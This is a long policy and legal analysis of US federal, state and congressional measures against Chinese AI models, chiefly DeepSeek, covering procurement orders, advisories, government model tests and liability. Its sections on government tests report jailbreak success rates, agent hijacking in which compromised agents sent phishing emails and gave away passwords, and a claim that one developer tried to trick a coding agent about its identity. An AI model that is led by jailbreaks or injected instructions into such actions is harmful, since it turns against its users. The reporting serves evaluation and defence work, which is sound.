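Neither clause makes every Federal Register notice part of a contract. According to SamSearch's *4.2303 FASCSA orders*, contractors can find an order in SAM, or, if it isn't there, the agency must identify it in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. The Acronis order was in SAM. Published accounts of the DeepSeek order mention a Federal Register notice but no SAM entry, so they don't establish that the order binds contractors generally. A company can check whether the order applies to it by searching SAM for "FASCSA order" and reading its own solicitations.

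Timing also limits the order's reach. Under clause 52.204-30, an order issued after the solicitation applies to a contract only if the agency amends the solicitation or modifies the contract. A vendor that won a five-year contract in 2025 therefore doesn't automatically break that contract by continuing to use DeepSeek. But the agency must take the product off its own systems whatever the contract says, which is still a commercial problem for the vendor.

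### Testing the phrase on five products

Most of the uncertainty comes from the words "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An "implementation" might be a working copy of a DeepSeek model or a service that runs one, but none of the published accounts reports a definition. The phrase could cover only products that contain or call a DeepSeek model, or it could cover anything made using one, even if no part of the model remains in the product.

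| Product | Does the narrow reading cover it? | Does the broad reading cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud | Yes | Yes |
| An American company's retrained version | Yes | Yes |
| A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Yes if DeepSeek released it, otherwise probably not | Yes |
| A product whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code | No | Yes |

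Agencies must remove DeepSeek's own app however they read the disputed phrase, because the app is a DeepSeek product. Every risk that DHS cites applies to it.

When an American cloud company hosts DeepSeek's weights, prompts go to that company and never reach China. But DeepSeek made the model, and the order covers DeepSeek's products with no exception for where they run, so an agency should stop using the model. The agency probably doesn't have to leave a cloud company that offers DeepSeek as one of many models, because the company can withdraw that option from government accounts and keep it for everyone else. Making agencies avoid every host that offers a DeepSeek model would be very disruptive, and DHS would presumably have stated such a requirement clearly.

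In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Most of the model still comes from DeepSeek, and retraining might not remove a hidden flaw. This is the clearest example of what the phrase seems designed to cover. A vendor could argue that its own testing has dealt with the risk. That would be a good reason to grant an exception, but the order would still cover the product.

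Whether US procurement rules reach a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 depends on who distilled it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models, made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Those are DeepSeek products, even though other companies built the underlying models. But anyone can use R1's published weights to generate training examples. Hugging Face, for instance, trained a Qwen model this way in a project to reproduce R1. The resulting file contains Alibaba's parameters, adjusted by Hugging Face, and none of DeepSeek's.

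It is hard to say whether the order covers a model like Hugging Face's. Someone ran a DeepSeek model to develop it, which fits the order's literal wording. But the usual security concern, that DeepSeek hid something in the weights, is weaker when only text has passed between the two models. The order also names only DeepSeek, so an agency can still use an ordinary Qwen model, and it would be odd to forbid that same model once it had been trained on R1's worked answers to maths problems.

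**A product whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code.** The broad reading is least plausible here. An agency would have to ask every supplier which coding assistants its staff had used, and ask the same about every free software library in the product. Few suppliers could answer, and the finished code contains no model to find. The broad reading still has some support, because FASCSA defines supply-chain risk to include tampering with a product's design or production, so a model that inserted weaknesses into code could fall within the act's purpose. But DHS would need to say much more than it has if it wanted agencies to investigate which coding assistants programmers used.

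A contractor could have trouble in this last case even if the finished product is acceptable. If its programmers use DeepSeek while writing software under a civilian contract, they are arguably using a prohibited product to perform that contract. The clause would then apply to the work, as long as the order covers the contract. The link to the contract would be much weaker if they had used DeepSeek earlier, on a commercial product that the company now sells to everyone. A National Law Review article about Acronis says contractors are "left to speculate" about what counts as prohibited use, and Acronis software is much easier to identify than a language model's contribution to code.

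On balance, agencies should treat the first three products as prohibited and the fifth as permitted. DHS most needs to publish guidance on the distilled Qwen model. Until it does, a cautious vendor will probably avoid any model derived from a DeepSeek model, including some that the order may not cover.

### Defence legislation and the Pentagon's list

Congress restricted DeepSeek's AI on defence systems seven months before DHS acted. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, off its systems and devices. The section also restricts contractors' use of that AI in defence work, and allows waivers for purposes such as research and testing. The act's intelligence provisions address DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national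 security systems. Together with DHS's order, these separate rules now cover most of the executive branch.

A rule that covers an application may not cover the underlying model. A separate Senate bill, S. 765, would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. According to Congress Docket, it covers the DeepSeek application and "any successor application or service" from High-Flyer or a company that High-Flyer owns. That wording clearly includes the chatbot, but it's less clear that it includes weights that an agency runs with its own software, and it would be hard to apply to an American company's retrained version. The DHS order is broader because it covers DeepSeek's products in general and other companies' products built with them.

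The Pentagon also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. A listed company must have one of several specified ties to China's military or defence industry. It must also provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, and operate "directly or indirectly in the United States" (Federal Register, 2026). A developer with American subsidiaries or customers easily meets the last condition, but one that only publishes free weights could argue that it doesn't operate in the country.

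The list began mainly as a public warning, but Congress later attached contracting rules to it through Section 805 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024. Those rules arrive in two stages:

- Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or one under its control.
- From 30 June 2027, it may not buy goods or services that a listed company produced or developed, even if it buys them through someone else.

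The first stage has little effect on open-weight models, because the Pentagon was unlikely to sign a contract with a Chinese developer anyway. The second could matter more, because if an American host sells the Pentagon access to a listed developer's model, the model is arguably a service that a listed company developed. But Section 805 exempts components, meaning items supplied as part of something else. A vendor that builds the same model into a logistics program could argue that the model is a component of the program it is selling. If the Pentagon accepts that argument, the 2027 rule will not cover the most common way a Chinese model would enter Pentagon systems.

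The Pentagon's choice of companies has also been unpredictable. Kharon reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon published a version of the list that added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD, then quickly withdrew it without explanation. The Pentagon issued another list in June. It had added Tencent, which also publishes open models, in January 2025, so the list can affect developers that the DeepSeek measures don't mention.

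A new law extends the list's effect to companies that sell no Chinese technology. It bars the Pentagon from contracting with firms that hire lobbyists who also work for Chinese military companies. Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* reports that contractors are struggling with the law's broad definition of lobbying. Although the law doesn't restrict AI models themselves, it gives American lobbyists with defence clients a strong reason to drop a listed developer, which could find it harder to argue its case in Washington.

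### State bans on government devices

States acted against DeepSeek well before DHS did, and generally by simpler means. Texas was first, early in 2025, when Governor Greg Abbott called DeepSeek "data-harvesting AI". New York followed on 10 February and Virginia a day later, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Fidelity's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* reports that in March, House Intelligence Committee members Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood wrote to governors urging them to ban the app on government equipment. Commerce Department bureaus had by then told their staff not to use it.

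In December 2022, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin barred ByteDance's and Tencent's apps, including TikTok and WeChat, from state devices and state-run wireless networks. Virginia's later *EO 46* calls for "similar restrictions" on DeepSeek, which it describes as a chatbot. The order binds contract employees as well as civil servants.

At public universities, such an order can affect people who don't work for the state. George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) applied the Virginia order to all university-owned devices and to the campus network two days after the order was signed. The network rule can stop a student from opening DeepSeek's website on a private laptop in the library, though the student can still reach it over a mobile connection.

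These bans work much better against the app than against the weights. A state can block DeepSeek's web address and remove the app from state phones, but it can't easily tell whether a contractor is using a retrained DeepSeek model on servers in another state. A ban on an "application" may not cover that model anyway. New York's measure applies to DeepSeek's AI application on devices and networks that the state government manages. George Mason forbids staff to "access or download" DeepSeek AI, so a researcher who downloads the weights to a university computer may well break the rule. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a researcher who sends questions to a copy hosted by an American company.

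### Why vendors may drop a model for everyone

Procurement rules can change what private customers get when a vendor sells them the same product it sells the government. Suppose a small company sells a document-search tool built on a retrained DeepSeek model to hospitals, law firms and federal agencies. If the agencies must remove the tool, the company can build a separate government version with a different model, switch models for everyone, or give up the federal sales.

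A vendor's choice depends mostly on cost. Suppose agencies pay a company $3 million a year, and switching every customer to a more expensive model would cost it $1 million a year. If a separate government version would cost $300,000, the company should build one. If that version would cost $2 million, because every update needs separate testing and security approval, the company should switch every customer instead. If the agencies pay only $200,000, it should give up their business. The same order can therefore change one vendor's whole product and have no effect on another's.

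Uncertainty gives vendors more reason to drop DeepSeek for all their customers. A vendor that keeps it for private customers has to prove to its federal customers that the two versions of its product never mix, and it risks penalties if it signs a false declaration. Its subcontractors may not know where their models came from. Large contractors sometimes avoid the problem by asking every supplier to exclude a named company, even for unrelated work. The National Law Review reports that the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, sent contractors notices about the Acronis order, though the order concerned only intelligence work.

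Lawyers have suggested similar caution about an American developer. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the Defense Department removed Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain in 2026, and that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision on a broad reading of FASCSA. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome then suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. This advice doesn't show how many contractors stopped. But if lawyers raise the possibility for a leading American developer, they are likely to raise it for DeepSeek, which has fewer defenders and cheaper substitutes.

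New contract terms could push vendors in the same direction without naming any developer. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the General Services Administration issued AI terms that its contracting officers can use immediately, ahead of a formal rule. Because much of the government buys through the agency's contracts, a vendor may find it easier to adopt the terms across its whole business than to keep separate records for federal work.

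FASCSA clauses cover only what a contractor supplies or uses in performing a contract, whereas Part B of Section 889 covers Huawei equipment anywhere in the contractor's business. A defence or civilian contractor can therefore keep a Chinese model in an unrelated commercial division if it keeps that division separate from its government work. Language models are also easier to separate than radios or antivirus software. A vendor can often change a setting to send government requests to one model and private requests to another, although it still has to test both.

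Amazon and Microsoft already run separate cloud regions for US government customers, so they can leave DeepSeek out of those regions and still offer it elsewhere. Mid-sized software vendors face the most pressure to drop it for all customers, because they depend on federal sales but can't cheaply maintain two products.

Companies that sell nothing to the government have no federal contracts to lose by using Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash, which the House committees criticised for using them, earn their money from travellers and people ordering food. A federal purchasing order gives these companies no legal reason to change models, though their larger business customers may ask about it. The order has even less effect on individuals who have downloaded the weights at home.

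## What can an official warning do?

A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore the DHS order on DeepSeek, but an official warning may be harder to dismiss because the company's customers, auditors and insurers can read it too. The agency that issues the warning can't control how any of them respond. After the same warning, one company may drop a model, another may test it, and a third may change nothing.

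### How advice turns into pressure

Suppose a hospital group uses a document-search tool built on Alibaba's Qwen, and an agency warns that the model tends to follow malicious instructions hidden in documents. The group breaks no law by keeping the tool, but its security team now has written notice of the risk and must record either a fix or a reason for accepting it. The next auditor can ask for that record. The insurer may add a question about Chinese models to its renewal form. If the matter reaches the board, the directors have to consider that, after a breach, a claimant could use the warning as evidence that they knew of the danger.

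All of these people have a reason to follow the warning even if it doesn't convince them, because they could be blamed for ignoring it and few of them would get credit for the money the model saves. A warning can therefore change a company's behaviour even when the evidence behind it is weak.

Price gives companies a reason to keep using Chinese models despite a warning. These companies are probably more like the rural carriers that kept buying Huawei equipment than the shops that dropped Kaspersky. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance, so a company that drops a Chinese model may have to pay more or accept a weaker one.

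A warning also works better when readers can tell from it what to do. The hospital could respond to the warning above by testing the tool with booby-trapped documents or by stopping it from sending emails. If the agency had only called Chinese AI a threat, the security team could have done little except remove the model or ignore the warning. American advisories let readers decide how to respond, but in some countries, such as Czechia, an official warning creates legal duties.

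### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI issued their main public warning about Chinese AI developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew.

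According to the agencies, the developers got round American companies' geographic restrictions by buying access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, and spread requests over several providers so that no single one would see the pattern. When one route was blocked, their software switched to another. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies also described fraudulent accounts.

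Some of the allegations are specific. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have got the period wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for free under a permissive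 licence. These problems are a reason to treat the list of models with some caution, though they don't disprove the campaign.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained publicly about Chinese distillation early in 2026, before the White House made the same accusation in April. In July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that officials were distinguishing ordinary distillation, which they praised, from covert, industrial-scale distillation, which they called theft. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, but the agencies were much more definite seven weeks later.

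Their advice is for the companies that were copied. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies do three things:

- detect suspicious accounts, prompts and patterns of use
- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less
- share what they find with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers

These recommendations don't help a bank or hospital decide whether to use Qwen, and keeping a Chinese model would not go against any of them. A company that read the advisory would learn that the developer is accused of theft and may face sanctions, which is a reason to worry about future versions and support, but it would learn nothing about whether its own copy is safe to run. The second recommendation could create a new risk for companies that use Chinese models. If American developers feed altered answers to suspected distillers, some of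 the errors could end up in those models, where users would have trouble spotting them.

The warning that officials considered and dropped in 2025 would probably have been more useful to a company choosing a model. Agencies could have used it to tell companies which uses to avoid, how to isolate a model and what to test. They would also have had to show that the models endanger the people who run them, which is harder than showing that the developers broke an American company's terms of use.

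A warning can still spread well beyond the readers it was written for. On 10 September WaterISAC, which shares security information with the water sector, relayed the advisory in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and filed the notice under "Security Preparedness", among other headings. Water utilities don't train frontier models, so they can't carry out the main recommendations. But a utility's security manager could easily take the notice as a reason to keep Chinese models out.

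### Government tests

Test results give a company more information to act on. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has tested several Chinese models against American ones, and its reports serve as warnings when the Chinese models perform poorly.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an AI agent malicious instructions to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent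 phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords in a simulated environment.

The hijacking result matters most to a company that uses the model, because the company is the victim. But CAISI's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so "12 times" could mean a rise from 1 percent to 12 percent or from 5 percent to 60 percent.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, and that one American model cost 35 percent less for similar performance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement gave companies choosing a model a far plainer message than anything the three agencies recommended a year later.

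A later test was about what a Chinese model could do to other people. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, jointly examined Kimi K3's hacking skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main exercises:

- **ExploitBench** gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, which the most capable models reached in 20 of 41 cases on average.
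- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest American models. The network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate way in.

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure maximum ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the gap in how useful the models are to a criminal is smaller than the gap in scores.

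CAISI had finished its own test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 earlier in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers CAISI controlled. It warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused to build attacks step by step on ten ExploitBench tasks.

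| Test | What the testers ran | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests with a jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528; the announcement does not specify how | 94% answered | 8% answered |
| Attack on a simulated network | Kimi K3, before its weights were public | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 for the most capable |
| ExploitBench | GLM-5.2, from downloaded weights | 21.4% | Opus 4.8: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
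| Rewriting software in another programming language | GLM-5.2, from downloaded weights | 41.7% | Opus 4.8: 60.7%; GPT-5.5: 78.0%; Mythos Preview: 80.1% |

Only the GLM-5.2 results clearly describe the downloaded file. The joint testers published their Kimi K3 results four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights, and said that the way the model was hosted had limited what they could test. UK AISI planned to test it again after the weights were released, on the same basis as other open-weight models. Hacking skill should be much the same in a downloaded copy, because it comes from the weights. Refusals are more likely to change, because a host can add filters that the file lacks, and anyone who runs the file can remove its trained refusals. None of these results covers where a hosted service sends its users' data.

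In its safeguard comparisons, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters switched on, and GLM-5.2 as bare weights. This fairly represents what each developer supplies, but a company that runs GLM-5.2 behind its own filters would have a safer product than the one CAISI tested.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each model, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI's automated system developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. A company that uses GLM-5.2 can therefore show its auditor CAISI's own results. A company that avoided every Chinese model because of the 2025 results on DeepSeek would be applying them too broadly.

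The warnings about Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, were sharper, and Z.ai itself was among the first to give one. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

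Twelve days later Anthropic, which sells competing models, published its own tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They compared GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders five months earlier. They also noted that defenders can use GLM-5.3.

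The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner used that comparison to argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The wider evidence is less alarming. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines scores into one index and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Either way, the finding is mainly a reason for companies to strengthen their defences, because a company that stops using GLM-5.3 is no safer from attackers who have it.

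### Letters to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

Congress can single out a company that uses a model, which the three agencies did not do. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China publicly named Airbnb and Anysphere before their inquiry into deployers had found anything. Over seven months, the committees sent document requests, held briefings and reviewed internal evaluation records from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash.

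A House committee can't fine a company for using Qwen or order it to stop, but it can burden the company with an inquiry. Lawyers and engineers have to assemble the records, and the company must hand over its own test results, including any bad ones, to people who will write about them. Committees can also issue subpoenas and call executives to a public hearing. Many other companies use the same models and can see this happen to a competitor without any further work by the committees.

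The pressure on a company probably depends on its customers. Anysphere sells a coding tool to software companies, whose security teams may well ask which model processes their code. Few people who book a room through Airbnb will care which model handles their refund.

Publicity may also make companies less willing to disclose which models they use. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said openly that the company relied heavily on Qwen. If such statements lead to congressional inquiries, other executives have a good reason not to make them. The committees already complain that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track, and this would make it harder.

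### When persuasion becomes coercion

The government may criticise a product and urge companies to drop it, but the First Amendment bars it from threatening a company to suppress someone else's speech. Three Supreme Court cases set out most of the law.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but it told distributors that it had a duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The US Supreme Court held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship, even though no official had banned a book.

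In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, had privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegation was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. The Court drew on four factors that lower courts use: the official's words and tone, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message referred to bad consequences for refusing.

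*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts. The Court held, six to three, that they had no standing because they hadn't shown that particular officials had caused particular removals. The platforms had their own policies and had often acted on them before the government contacted them. The Court didn't decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

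These cases protect speech, but courts have not settled whether hosting a model's weights counts as speech. If it does, courts would probably treat two hypothetical letters to an American cloud company that offers Kimi K3 very differently.

In the first letter, CISA encloses the British and American test results, points out that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, and suggests that the company add filters and tell its customers. CISA offers a technical briefing and does not ask for a reply. The letter is persuasion because CISA has little power over the company and mentions no penalty, so it would very likely be lawful even if the company removed Kimi K3 the next day.

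The second letter comes from a Commerce Department official while the company is waiting for export licences for its overseas data centres. The official is "disappointed" to see Kimi K3 on offer, remarks that the department values cooperative partners when it reviews licences, and asks for written confirmation within ten days that the model is gone. A court would probably call this coercion, even though the letter contains no explicit threat. The official has power over licences the company badly needs and links them to an unrelated decision about a model, much as Vullo allegedly did. The request for confirmation is a way to check compliance, as the police visits were in Rhode Island.

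Many real messages fall in between. An official may tell a company about an existing legal duty, such as the duty not to supply DeepSeek to a civilian agency under a contract the DHS order covers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that sanctions were "on the table" was a threat, but he directed it at Chinese developers over alleged theft, not at American companies for hosting their models. The same remark would look different if an official made it privately to a host while asking it to remove a model.

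Letters from Congress are usually safer for the government, because legislators can't punish a company on their own. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court considered Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter pressing Amazon to stop promoting a book she said spread misinformation about Covid-19. The court held that the letter was probably lawful, partly because a single senator had no regulatory power over Amazon. Two committee chairmen with subpoena powers have more leverage than one senator, but a request for documents about Qwen is still very different from the second letter.

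A court might never review even the second letter. The host could sue, but it may not want to risk its licences. In *Bantam Books* the publishers sued instead of the distributor, but Moonshot probably couldn't do the same, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American customer who lost access to the model would face the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because the host could say it had dropped Kimi K3 for its own security reasons. Winning damages would be harder still. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

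## Who would be liable for hosting or using a foreign model?

A company that has been warned about a risk pays for the resulting harm only if someone can hold it liable. Suppose an attacker hijacks a support assistant that runs on a Chinese open-weight model and copies the records of 200,000 American customers. The customers may want to sue the model's developer, but an American court can hear the claim only if the developer has enough connection with the place where they sue. A company that only publishes weights may have very little. Even if the customers win, they will have trouble collecting the money in China.

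The licence is another obstacle. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Both are standard open-source licences that provide software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. Under Apache 2.0, an American company that redistributes Qwen3 with a warranty must reimburse Alibaba for any liability Alibaba incurs because of that warranty.

Companies that use these models often have no contract with the developer to sue under either. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of the models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If those summaries leaked, guests could sue Airbnb and perhaps the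 company that runs the servers. Cloud contracts commonly cap what a host owes its customer at about a year's fees, so the company using the model may bear most of the loss.

### The hosting order and the limits of presidential power

The executive order that the White House considered in 2025 would have put more of this risk on hosts. A source told Axios that the order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and took liability for any breach. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says officials drafted the order, but it cites the Axios story, which says only that they considered it. No text is public, and the description doesn't specify whether a "breach" means a break-in at the host or at its customer, or whether the host's liability would have a limit.

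A president could impose parts of such a rule without Congress. Agencies could refuse to buy cloud services from a host unless it accepted liability for breaches of the agencies' data. A president might also try to make government contractors give the same guarantee to their private customers, who could then sue for breach of contract. That would be harder to defend, because courts blocked President Biden's order requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19, largely because they doubted that his power over federal purchasing went that far.

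The president can also use powers that Congress has delegated. Under the ICTS rules, the Commerce Department can set conditions on transactions, so it might allow hosting only with specified security measures. A host that broke those conditions would pay a penalty to the government, and none of that money would go to its customers.

No president can give those customers a new federal right to damages. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that only Congress can create a private right to sue under federal law. State legislatures can create such rights under state law. An executive order could still affect these lawsuits, because a plaintiff could cite its security requirements as evidence of what a careful host would do.

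President Trump faced similar limits when he tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress declined to block the state laws, so in December 2025 he signed an order that threatened the states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funds, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The order also directed White House advisers to ask Congress for a law overriding the state rules (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A hosting order would probably work the same way, in that it could frighten hosts immediately, but the administration would need Congress to make hosts compensate customers.

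### Claims that need no new law

The law firm Kennedys points out that companies can be liable even without AI-specific rules, because regulators and private claimants can use general law.

| Claim | Who brings it | What they must prove | Weakest element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | People or companies that suffered harm | A duty of care, careless conduct, causation, and a kind of loss the law compensates | Causation |
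| Consumer deception | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | A misleading statement or omission that would matter to a reasonable customer | The misleading statement |
| Poor data security | The same regulators and, in some states, consumers | Unreasonable security that caused, or for regulators was likely to cause, substantial injury | Unreasonable security |
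| False certification | The Justice Department or a whistleblower | A false claim for federal money, knowledge that it was false, and importance to the decision to pay | Knowledge |
| Securities fraud | Investors | A misleading statement that matters to investors, intent or recklessness, reliance, and a resulting loss | Importance to investors |
| Trade-secret theft | The American developer whose model someone copied | A protected secret, improper acquisition, and use by a host that knew or had reason to know | The existence of a secret |

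**Negligence.** A public warning helps the claimant show that the danger was foreseeable, but the company can reply that the attacker would have succeeded against any model. The claimant could answer that defence with test results. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was hijacked 12 times as often as American models. If that ratio held for the attack in question, about 11 of every 12 successful hijackings would have failed against an American model. Courts sometimes reason this way in toxic chemical cases, where a doubled risk can be enough to show that the chemical was "more likely than not" the cause. But the ratio might not hold for a real product, which has its own filters and permissions. A claimant who has only a general warning about Chinese AI has no ratio to cite. Many states also refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, which are the main losses in most data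 breaches.

**Consumer deception.** A company risks a deception claim mainly when it makes promises about its models. Airbnb told Reuters that its Chinese models run only through approved American service providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected". If that were untrue, a regulator could challenge the statement. The Trump administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The plan is meant to embarrass companies without restricting the models, but it would also give regulators many more statements to check.

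**Data security.** A company's security is hard to call unreasonable just because it uses a Chinese model, especially if the model runs on isolated servers. The case for liability is stronger if the company gave the model access to passwords and ignored a test that showed how easily attackers could hijack it. After some kinds of breach, California lets consumers claim at least about $100 each without proving individual losses, so 200,000 Californians could claim $20 million.

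**False certification.** A contractor runs a serious risk of liability under the False Claims Act if it certifies that its product contains no DeepSeek model when its engineers' notes show that it does. The contractor would owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and a whistleblower would receive part of the recovery. Deliberate ignorance and recklessness both count as knowing that the claim is false. But a contractor has a good defence if it made the inquiry its contract requires and a supplier gave it a false answer. That defence will be common because it is difficult to prove which model another was derived from.

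**Securities fraud.** Investors have already brought class actions over misleading AI claims, including one against the data company Innodata, according to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse. A company's silence is rarely enough for such a suit, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a pure omission can't support the usual kind of private fraud claim. A false statement about Chinese models would also have to matter to investors, and companies often spend little on these models. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It is easier to argue that a company's dependence on a model matters to investors. DoorDash estimated that one embedded model would take six months to replace, so a company in that position would risk a fraud claim if it told investors that it could switch any model within days.

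If OpenAI or Anthropic sued an American host for trade-secret theft for running a Chinese model distilled from its own, the company would first have to explain how answers it sells to the public can be secret. A federal appeals court's decision in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers some help. In that case, a competitor used software to copy insurance quotes in bulk from a public website, and the court said that taking a whole database this way could be theft even though anyone could look up a single quote. The allegation that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts would also help to show that they got the answers by improper means.

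The host could also argue that running a model is not using the trade secrets that went into building it. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California court held that Intel did not use Silvaco's secret source code merely by running finished software that someone else had built with it. The court compared Intel to a person who eats a pie without seeing the recipe. A host that runs finished weights seems to be in much the same position.

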